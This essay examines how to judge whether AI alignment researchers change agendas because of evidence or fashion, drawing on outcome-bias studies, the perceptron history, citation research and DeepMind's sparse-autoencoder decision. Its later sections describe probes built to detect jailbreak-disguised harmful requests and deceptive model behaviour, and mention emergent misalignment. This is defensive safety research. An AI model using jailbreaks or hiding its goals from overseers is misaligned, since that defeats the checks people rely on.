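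Alignment also has no equivalent of the visitors who saw no download counts, so nobody knows how popular each agenda would be if researchers chose independently. Workshop organisers could get a rough idea by asking participants to rate agendas privately before any discussion, then comparing the ratings with the agendas those participants work on. Poor private ratings for a crowded agenda would be a reason to suspect fashion.

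## How knowing the outcome distorts judgments of past pivots

Nadia's evidence in May for switching from debate to monitoring was weak, and later results won't change that. But if in five years monitoring has caught several dangerous AI systems and debate has produced nothing useful, her colleagues will probably remember her as someone who saw early what the field needed. If debate succeeds and monitoring fails, they may remember her as someone who switched to get a grant.

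Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Hindsight bias is a related mistake, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 demonstration of hindsight bias. His participants read a scenario, learned how it ended, and estimated how likely that ending would have seemed to people who hadn't heard it. Their estimates were higher than those that uninformed participants gave.

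Hindsight bias would lead someone to think that Nadia must have seen monitoring's success coming. Someone with outcome bias might accept that she couldn't have, and still think better of her decision because monitoring succeeded. A dated forecast helps with hindsight bias because it records how likely success seemed at the time. But people can believe the forecast and still let the result influence how they judge the decision.

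### Surgeons, gamblers and card players

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students were told to rate the quality of the thinking, yet they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

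Over all matched pairs of cases, success added 0.70 points to the students' ratings. The effect might have been larger if each student hadn't seen both versions of every case. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven showed the bias anyway, and so did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings from students who said that outcomes should not count. These students still rated successful decisions higher, though only by about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

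Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description revealed, so another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On the same 60-point scale, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Similarly, a researcher's change of agenda may look worse if the people she left behind do better, even if her new work goes well.

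In the experiment that most resembles a pivot, students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Each would win $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate won with the unknown deck, switched to the half-red deck and won again. In another, the classmate lost with the unknown deck, switched and lost again.

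A red card from the mystery deck is evidence that the deck contains many red cards, so the winner had a reason to stay and the loser had a reason to switch. The loser therefore made the better decision. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

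### A larger replication and higher stakes

These were small studies of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant read only one version, much as people outside a laboratory see only one outcome. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This 1.1-point gap was larger than in the original study, perhaps partly because participants had to say whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision.

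Most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not, and even they gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the group is too small for a precise estimate. The difference between the two samples matters in practice because most of the online participants would first need persuading that outcomes should not count, while most of the original students already accepted this but failed to follow it.

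Participants lost nothing by rating a decision badly, but Aiyer and colleagues also describe research with higher stakes. König-Kersting and colleagues reported in 2021 that the results of risky investments affected people's trust in financial agents even when those results were due to chance. Lefgren, Platt and Price found in 2015 that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, including narrow losses that gave them almost no information. Emerson and colleagues found a similar bias among researchers in a 2010 experiment. They sent peer reviewers invented manuscripts that differed only in their results, and the reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the one with a positive finding.

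People may even apply outcome bias to decisions whose results they don't yet know. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found, contrary to their expectations, that people tried harder to improve their chances when success was already likely. They suggest that an anticipatory form of outcome bias is the reason. If alignment researchers behave this way, they will neglect long shots, even though raising an agenda's chance of success from 5% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 90% to 95%.

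### Sorting 200 switches by success

Suppose researchers make 100 pivots purely because of evidence, and 60 succeed. They make another 100 switches purely because of fashion, and 40 succeed. A historian who can't see their reasons calls every successful move wise and every failed one faddish.

| | Succeeded, so called wise | Failed, so called faddish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-driven pivots | 60 | 40 |
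| Fashion-driven switches | 40 | 60 |

The historian has called 40 good decisions fashion-driven and 40 fashion-driven decisions good. That is 80 mistakes in 200 judgments, compared with about 100 from tossing a coin.

Judging pivots by their outcomes is less accurate when most agendas fail, as many in alignment probably will. If 15 of the 100 evidence-driven pivots succeed and 10 of the fashion-driven switches do, the historian makes 95 mistakes. In 85 of them, a researcher who had good evidence for moving gets a reputation for following fashion.

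### When an outcome is fair evidence

In the first version of the example, outcomes are still informative. Someone who learns only that a move succeeded should raise their estimate of the probability that it was evidence-driven from 50% to 60%. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of reasoning when the person judging doesn't know what the decider knew. For example, they say it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions after a space-shuttle accident until more information arrives. Similarly, if Ruth's old agenda collapses a year after she leaves, she may have seen unpublished failures.

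A judge should give an outcome more weight when the deciders have a motive to misdescribe what they knew, because their own account is then less reliable. The outcome should count for less as the records improve, and for nothing once the judge knows everything the decider knew. Readers know that much in Nadia's case, including her near-tie on short articles and the test she cancelled, so monitoring's later success can't make her decision any better.

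Outcomes also help people estimate the odds for similar decisions in future. A funder who saw all 200 results, and knew which moves followed evidence and which followed fashion, would have good reason to believe that one way of choosing agendas works better than the other. A researcher's own record could be informative too if it were long enough, though few people pivot as many as five times. Five successes in a row, if independent, would raise the chance that she usually moves on evidence from 50% to 88%.

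### The retreat from perceptrons

Neural networks are the basis of today's leading AI systems, but few AI researchers worked on them in the 1970s. The best-known early version was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It learned to classify images by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Its main rival was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

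In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured the symbolic approach, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple versions of Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do. They proved, for instance, that a single-layer perceptron couldn't tell whether an image contained an odd or even number of active points if each of its units saw only a small part of the image. They also doubted that more layers would help much, but they did not prove this.

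*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) reports that people took two mathematicians' proofs to mean that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon neural networks. On that account, the retreat was an exemplary evidence-driven pivot, because everyone left in response to a fatal flaw.

The dates don't fit this account very well. Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), reports that two of the three leading American groups had stopped before the book appeared. One of them, at the research institute SRI, ran out of money in 1966 and moved into robotics. Growth in US science funding had slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted applications. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, probably Rosenblatt's only funder, told Olazaran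 that well before 1969 Rosenblatt had tried and failed to attract more money. Unless the book's arguments reached these people early, it can't have prompted their decisions.

The proofs also covered much less than people concluded from them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had treated an early, simple design as the final one, and wrote that the capabilities of perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored".

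People's judgment of the retreat then changed with events. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of competing explanations of intelligence as evidence for their own approach. In a profile published in 1981, Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He regretted making the book so thorough that it left nothing for students to prove.

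By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Papert wrote that people in AI had used *Perceptrons* as proof that such networks were "universally bad", although more than half of the book described surprising things that perceptrons could do. Minsky reportedly told a conference that he regretted the book's chilling effect. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, Papert remarks that the standard history had given him a part in a romantic story with the resonances of a fairy tale. What researchers had known in 1969 did not change between Minsky's boast and his regret. Judgments of the people who stopped working on sparse autoencoders could reverse just as easily.

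A fair judgment of the retreat has to use what people knew around 1970. Nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers, and funders were losing interest. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's early funding, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Those were respectable reasons for one researcher to work on something else, but they didn't justify believing that mathematics had ruled out the whole approach. Block's review shows that an informed person could see this at the time.

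Some of Olazaran's evidence may itself be distorted by hindsight. He interviewed people in the United States in the autumn of 1989, after neural networks had recovered. Bernard Widrow, who led the other group that stopped early, told him that Minsky and Papert's results had been "pretty much irrelevant" to his more sophisticated work. Widrow may have thought so in 1969, but it was easier to say twenty years later. Block wasn't neutral, since he was Rosenblatt's ally, but he wrote before anyone knew what would become of neural networks.

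Olazaran also assumes that technical superiority can't explain why a scientific controversy ends, because the ending determines which side people regard as superior. Anyone who starts with this assumption will find social causes whatever happened, so his chronology is more useful than his explanation.

### Agendas that nobody went back to

People only know that the retreat was damaging because a few researchers carried on through the 1970s and others later joined them. If everyone had stopped for good, the decision would still look sound. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Newell and Simon's argument from the absence of rivals was vulnerable to it, since a rival approach with hardly any money or staff was unlikely to produce a competing explanation.

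Denicoff recalled that researchers often told him they would have succeeded with another year or another million dollars. Most were probably wrong, but a funder who refuses the extra year never learns which of them were right.

If researchers abandon 100 agendas, 20 of which would have worked, and others later revive ten of the 100 at random, the revivals will include about two of the 20. The public record will then show about two mistaken exits and 98 that appear sound. Staying too long is easier to see as a mistake because it produces years of disappointing results under the researcher's own name. Judging by visible outcomes therefore makes leaving an agenda look safer than it is.

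Stories about persistence make it look more successful than it is, because historians write about the stubborn few who turned out to be right and seldom about people who stayed with an idea that never worked. The perceptron case is famous because researchers later reversed their verdict on it, so it is poor evidence of how often researchers abandon an idea too soon.

A funder could randomly choose a few of the agendas it was about to drop and support them for another two years. Their results would give a rough estimate of how many of the dropped agendas might have worked. This would be expensive, and two years may be too short, but studying the surviving agendas can't provide the same information.

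### How to judge a past pivot fairly

To judge past pivots fairly, an investigator needs to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. One way is to list everyone who published on an agenda in a given year and find out what each was working on three years later. That list would include people who stayed and people whose switches nobody remembers, whereas asking colleagues for memorable examples would mostly produce triumphs and disasters.

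The next task is to reconstruct what each person knew at the time. The file should contain papers, messages, grant applications and decision logs from before the change of direction, and leave out memoirs and later interviews. Whoever assembles it can easily let the outcome influence which documents they choose. Fischhoff's participants rated different details of a scenario as relevant depending on which outcome they had heard. A fixed rule, such as including every relevant document from the previous 12 months, leaves less room for this bias than choosing the documents that seem most revealing.

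Judges should then read the file without learning the result. Registered Reports work in a similar way, with journal reviewers assessing a study's plan before its results exist. The investigator should remove names and ask the judges afterwards whether they recognised the case. Removing names won't disguise famous cases such as the perceptron from AI researchers, so those cases need judges from other fields.

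Warning judges about outcome bias won't be enough if they already know how the decision turned out. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the mistake doesn't eliminate it, and they suggested reanalysing the decision from the decision maker's viewpoint. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues that offers some support for this approach. In that study, drawing judges' attention to people's intentions before they evaluated the decisions reduced the bias.

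Each judge should score the reasoning alone, before any discussion. The eight earlier questions can guide the scoring, but the main one is whether the evidence in the file justified the move. Judges should also estimate how likely the old and new agendas were to succeed, and should be free to answer that the file contains too little information to tell.

The investigator should reveal the outcomes only after the judges have scored the moves, and can then use them to check the scores. Over many cases, moves the judges rated highly should succeed more often than the rest. If they don't, the judges may be rewarding eloquent explanations instead of good reasons.

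This check needs a large sample. If evidence-driven moves succeed 60% of the time and fashion-driven moves 40%, then with ten of each, the fashion-driven group would do at least as well by luck about 24% of the time. With 100 of each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Alignment may not have 200 well-documented moves, so an investigator would probably have to include cases from neighbouring fields.

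## What publication records show about scientists who change topic

Alignment may not have 200 well-documented moves, but publication records cover millions of scientists who changed topic. Although the records don't include motives, an outside event occasionally gives one group of researchers a reason to move that a similar group lacks. Comparing the two groups then shows what followed.

### How far a paper strays from its author's past

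In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far 25.8 million papers departed from their authors' earlier work. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited before, using each journal's share of the citations. Their measure, pivot size, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no journals in common.

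Suppose a researcher has always taken half her citations from journal A and half from journal B, and her new paper takes half from B and half from C. Only B appears in both lists, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each list has a length of √0.5, and the product of the lengths is 0.5. The similarity is therefore 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, and the pivot size is also 0.5. If she had cited A and B equally again, the pivot size would have been 0, and if she had cited only C, it would have been 1. Every paper has a pivot size, including papers by people who don't intend to change agenda.

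Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, meaning they were in the top 5% for citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. Hill and colleagues call this gap the pivot penalty and found it in nearly every field.

The gap doesn't prove that moving reduces impact, because people who move may differ from people who stay. Some may move because their work is already going badly. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found such a difference in doctoral applications at one American university. Applicants who wanted to change discipline had slightly weaker academic records than those who didn't, and also did worse at admission and graduation. To isolate the effect of moving, Hill and colleagues looked for events that made people move regardless of their records.

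### A push from retracted papers

Journals retract a paper when they no longer consider it reliable. A retraction gives researchers who built on the paper evidence against their own line of work, arrives on a known date, and has little to do with what is popular. Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had cited a paper before it was retracted, and matched them with similar researchers who hadn't. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group to cancel out anything that affects both equally.

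After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.025 more than that of the comparison group. Among those who had cited the paper repeatedly, the rise was 0.037. People who relied on the paper more moved further, which is hard to explain if the retraction wasn't the cause.

These shifts are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the researchers probably didn't pivot in the sense of moving most of their effort. An average of 0.025 could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that 5% shifted by 0.5 and the rest didn't shift at all.

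The affected researchers' hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and by 0.7 points among those who had cited the paper repeatedly. If hit rates started near 5%, the affected researchers lost about one hit in 12 overall, and those who had cited the paper repeatedly lost about one in seven.

Moving may not account for all of that loss. If the hit rate falls in a straight line from 7.4% to 2.2% across the whole pivot-size scale, an extra 0.025 of pivot size should lower it by about 0.13 percentage points, and an extra 0.037 by about 0.19. The actual falls were at least three times as large. A forced move may lower the hit rate more than a chosen one, or the retraction may also have hurt people who stayed, for instance because other scientists stopped citing the area. A retraction can make a topic unfashionable as well as unreliable, so even the moves it prompts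 aren't purely a response to evidence.

It is still about as close as publication records come to isolating evidence-driven moves, and the researchers who made those moves lost impact. A fall in citations after a switch is therefore poor evidence that the switch was unwise. A fair test would compare these researchers' impact with what they would have achieved by staying on a topic after it lost one of its foundations. The comparison group doesn't show this, because its members' foundations were intact. Similarly, Ruth's loss from moving lowers the value of her alternative without making it a mistake.

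### A pull from COVID-19

The pandemic drew researchers to a new topic rather than driving them from an old one. Demand for work on COVID-19 was enormous, so papers about it gained citations. But many of the researchers who wrote them had moved far from their previous work, and Hill and colleagues found that large pivots offset most of the gain.

COVID-19 was fashionable in the sense that attention and money moved to it very quickly. It was also an emergency that changed which questions were worth answering, and that is one good reason to leave a research agenda. A virologist who took it up in March 2020 had both reasons, and the citation figures can't separate them.

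The result does suggest that researchers gain most from following a fashion when the popular topic is close to their previous work. They get the extra attention and incur little of the penalty, which may cancel out the benefit for someone from a more distant field. Alignment agendas often require similar skills, so a researcher there can switch to a popular one with a fairly small penalty.

### Citations reward popular topics

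Citations are also a biased measure of whether a switch was wise, because a paper's count depends partly on how many people later write about its topic. Suppose 100 papers appear on each of two topics in one year, and each paper published the next year cites ten of the earlier papers on its own topic. If 300 papers appear on the first topic that next year and 50 on the second, the original papers receive an average of 30 citations each on the first topic and five on the second. The papers on the first topic look six times as influential even if the two sets are equally good.

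*The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (2021) examined eight disciplines and found that papers on growing topics received more citations, after allowing for factors such as the journal and the number of authors. It did not determine how much of this advantage reflects better research. It also warned that judging researchers by citations may encourage them to publish on hyped topics. Citation counts may therefore make a switch driven by fashion look wiser than a well-reasoned move away from a popular topic.

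### When staying put costs more

The pivot penalty is an average over all of science, and it can reverse when a whole field changes direction. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. In late 2012, a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than expected on a standard test of image recognition. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then displaced much of the statistical work these researchers had been doing.

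For each year, the team scored how similar in meaning each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Before the shift, this score had no clear link with citations. Afterwards, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. Researchers who were already successful or worked in established teams changed more slowly.

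Some of the citation loss might reflect the old topics becoming less popular. Bao and colleagues report that the pattern still holds after checks for this and for people who stopped publishing. The effect is modest, and it doesn't show why anyone moved, because AlexNet's result was strong evidence for deep learning and also made it fashionable.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Hill and colleagues. Pivot size measures how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, so once an author has published several papers on a new topic, the next one counts as a small pivot. The penalty therefore applies mainly to the first papers after a move. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes an analysis by Tao Jia and colleagues of more than 14,000 physicists. Those who entered a new field and stayed were likely to write papers that were cited more than their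 earlier ones. This is encouraging for anyone considering a move, but it leaves out people who tried a new field and soon gave up.

Researchers can also limit the penalty by choosing which topic they move to. High-energy physicists had reason to reconsider their plans after the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2010, found nothing that existing theory hadn't predicted. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) compared what 2,094 of them worked on in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019. Research on dark matter grew rapidly, largely because physicists moved there from neutrinos and the electroweak force, and some string theory research shifted to black holes. Physicists generally moved to areas where they could reuse what they knew.

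Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed topic more, while those with large networks changed less. Gautheron points out that adapting to a changing field can be conformist, as when people join a bandwagon. The collider's disappointing results gave physicists a reason to look elsewhere, but dark matter's growing popularity may have influenced where they looked. The study also left out everyone who had quit high-energy physics altogether, some of whom may have responded most strongly to the evidence.

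### Whether scientists switch more than they used to

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that physicists, at least, have come to change topic more often, as one might expect if fashion increasingly governed science. The main analysis covered 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. It linked two of a physicist's papers if they shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. It counted a switch whenever two successive papers belonged to different topics.

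But the number of topics per physicist hardly changed over the century. Careers that run AAABBB and ABABAB both cover two topics, but the first contains one switch and the second contains five. The rise in switching came mostly from people alternating between topics they worked on at the same time. They weren't abandoning topics more often, so the rise isn't evidence that people have become quicker to give up on an agenda.

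Zeng and colleagues also found that scientists who often switched topics tended to get fewer citations per paper at every career stage. They tended to publish less than other scientists in the first 12 years of their careers and more after that. Established scientists may have the students and collaborators to keep several topics going, whereas a beginner who divides her time may finish little.

By contrast, a much larger study found that topic switching declined from 1950 to 2020, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of such research. The study, *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025), covered 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from that period.

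The two results may be compatible. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) distinguishes how often scientists switch topics from how far they move, and notes that Zeng and colleagues measured frequency, while Yang measured distance using the overlap between the references in new and old papers. Scientists could be switching more often but between closer topics. The samples also differ, since prolific physicists aren't typical of scientists in general.

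In Yang's results, switching looks harmful if success means being among the most cited papers, but a one-standard-deviation increase in switching also made a paper 39% more likely to be disruptive. Disruptive roughly means that later authors cite the paper without citing the work it built on. Switching therefore looks valuable for turning a field in a new direction, which is usually what alignment researchers are attempting when they leave a crowded agenda to start another.

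### Whether scientists chase hot topics

*Do scientists trace hot topics?* (2013) concluded that scientists generally follow hot topics, and that those with more co-authors tend to work on hotter ones. But a topic may be hot because someone has just made it tractable.

Studies of co-authors help explain why scientists change topic. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) covered 20 topics in physics, computing, biology and medicine. For scientists who had never published on a topic, the team counted contacts with co-authors who already worked on it, then checked who took it up in the following years. Even one such contact made a scientist much more likely to do so, and further contacts raised the chance again. For most topics, several contacts together raised it by more than their separate effects would predict.

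Prominent co-authors had more influence. In all 20 topics, scientists were more likely to take up the topic if their co-authors were among its most productive 10% of authors than if they were among the least productive 10%. Their earlier papers together had been on other subjects, so the scientists may have picked up the new topic in conversation. A co-author was less likely to follow a prominent scientist who usually worked with many people.

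This looks like social influence, but Venturini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out selection. People choose collaborators who resemble them, and two similar people may arrive at the same topic independently. Even if the influence is real, it needn't be fashion, since an experienced co-author can make the switch easier by teaching a newcomer the methods.

Nobel laureates are a useful contrast because they need little further prestige. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that papers on a laureate's prizewinning topic were cited more after the prize than before. Laureates nevertheless tended to move to new topics that attracted fewer citations than the old ones. This fits the idea that worry about reputation keeps people on popular topics, since those with the safest reputations were willing to leave. They may also have thought their main question was solved, or wanted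 a change.

The speed of a topic's rise also doesn't show whether researchers switched to it because of evidence or fashion. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) analysed papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found that topics changed in abrupt jumps. An information cascade could produce such a jump, but so could a breakthrough that many researchers read about at the same time.

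### Counts of alignment papers by topic

Alignment and the wider field of AI safety have grown too quickly for changes in each topic's share of papers to show much about individual researchers' choices. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that, between 2020 and 2025, work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of the total to 32.5%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on robustness, defences, controlling capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% to 60%.

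These figures may not show a mass departure from theory. According to the paper, shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, and the 2020 percentages are what 19 interpretability papers and six agent foundations papers would give in a total of 34. The number of safety papers has also grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 26 at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2020 and 744 in 2025. Applying the shares to those totals gives a rough estimate of how many papers each topic had.

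| Subject | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Implied papers, 2020 | Implied papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 15 | 242 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 5 | 4 |
| Robustness, defence, control and threats | 18% | 60% | 5 | 446 |

The two counts cover different conferences and may define safety differently, so the implied numbers are only illustrative. By these figures, agent foundations could have lost nearly all its share without losing any researchers, and interpretability grew about sixteenfold while its share fell. Many theorists also publish outside these conferences, and neither count includes that work.

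Most of the growth came from newcomers. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had the backing of a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 from 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that full-time technical staff at safety organisations grew by 21% a year. At that rate, about 61% of the staff in 2025 would have arrived since 2020 even if nobody had left. If newcomers mostly chose recent subjects, perhaps because of fashion, the field's balance would change greatly even if no existing researcher changed topic.

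Labels are a further problem, because an agenda can succeed so completely that people stop regarding it as safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method had become a standard part of building language models. It lists no separate milestone after 2017 for reward modelling, an older agenda that continued under the newer name. It concludes that research directions rarely die and are usually absorbed into other work, so a falling paper count may reflect a change of name.

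Counts for a single year are even weaker evidence of motive. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's survey, lists 34 papers on testing what models are capable of, 13 on testing how well they act autonomously and 11 on testing whether they understand their own situation. These numbers show where publishable work was plentiful. The survey also describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. Researchers may have rushed to the topic because the first result was surprising and easy to build on, or because it was widely discussed.

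To learn about motive, an investigator would have to follow individual authors from year to year and compare their moves with dated results, as Hill and colleagues did with retractions. If a well-run test discredited a method, the investigator could compare authors whose papers depended on that method with authors who worked on related topics, heard the same talk and applied to the same funders. If the first group moved away much more than the second, the result probably influenced their move. If both groups moved equally, and to the same popular topic, fashion would be the more likely explanation.

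Journal citations would be the wrong measure of pivot size here. Nadia's move from debate to monitoring would score near zero if her papers on both cited the same few conferences, even though she changed her whole team's agenda. Comparing the meaning of the texts, as Bao and colleagues did, should work better. The small number of people is a harder problem. Hill and colleagues had 164,988 affected researchers to detect an average shift of 0.025, while many alignment agendas have fewer than 20 researchers.

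## Google DeepMind's decision to cut back sparse autoencoder research

When fewer than 20 researchers work on an agenda, one well-recorded decision may be more informative than any count of papers. The best-documented evidence-driven pivot in alignment came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Smith and colleagues published the team's main experiment along with their doubts about it, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

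### The team's bet

The team had invested heavily in SAEs. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Google called the collection "groundbreaking" in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*.

The most ambitious hope was that an SAE's latents, the items in its dictionary, would be the concepts the model itself uses. By early 2025 the team thought existing SAEs were far from that, and it wasn't sure such "true concepts" existed. An approximate picture of a model might still be enough to detect whether it was only pretending to share its developers' goals. Such a tool ought to make something new possible already, so the team looked for a practical task on which SAEs might beat a good simple method. A result that came close would also have encouraged the team, provided the SAE was doing something genuinely different.

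### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

The team chose the task of recognising harmful requests, even when they contain a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). It took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another, then added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. It also wrote prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

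This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 similar ones for checking the results. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training set. They came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and new kinds of harmless prompts, such as requests for synonyms of a text's key words.

An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it uses all the activations in one layer of the network. The team worried that such a probe might pick up accidental features of the training set. A probe limited to a few latents would be less able to do this, and if those latents represented concepts such as danger or violence, it should work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

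Instead, the dense probe generalized better than the probes that used sparse autoencoder latents. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 latents did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

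The team then considered whether the test had been unfair because the SAEs were trained on general text rather than a chat model's conversations. Training them further on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the network's activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 points on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat. The SAEs were apparently discarding information that a probe needs to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

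SAEs did help with the experiment itself. One latent that separated the two original datasets very well seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed several such clues before the final comparison. That probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same clues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

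### Early successes that disappeared

A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues had reported a much broader search for tasks on which SAE probes outperform other methods, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they chose the method that performed best on validation data and scored it on unseen test data. They did this once with five standard methods and again with SAE probes added.

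With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this because an SAE loses some information. They hoped SAEs would do better in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, mislabelled up to half the examples, or changed the style or language of the test prompts. SAE probes had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. One latent that recognised the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on test prompts translated into French.

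Several early results had looked better than this, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* gives the comparisons that undid them.

| Apparent advantage of SAEs | Fairer comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on some datasets with many wrong labels | Choose the method before seeing test scores | No reliable way to tell when the SAE would win |
| Revealing accidental clues, such as AI-written text ending in a full stop more often | Run an ordinary probe over general text and see what it responds to | The ordinary probe revealed the clue too |
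| Winning on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, by using the whole prompt and not just its end | Let the ordinary probe use the whole prompt as well | The SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7% |

The last row may explain why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic team had used the whole prompt but tested only one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues thought its baseline was weak. SAEs still had a practical advantage in finding accidental clues, because public tools already existed for looking up what each latent responds to.

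If SAEs had been improving quickly, DeepMind would have had a good case for waiting. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found at most a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing scores.

### Why one failed test was not enough

Smith and colleagues called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, and two other groups that had found SAEs did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering its output. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

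In an online exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the DeepMind team's leader gave two further reasons. First, SAEs had accumulated known faults, such as failing to capture some concepts and having latents that often didn't respond when their concept was present. Second, the few successes on practical tasks seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. The leader thought useful applications should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

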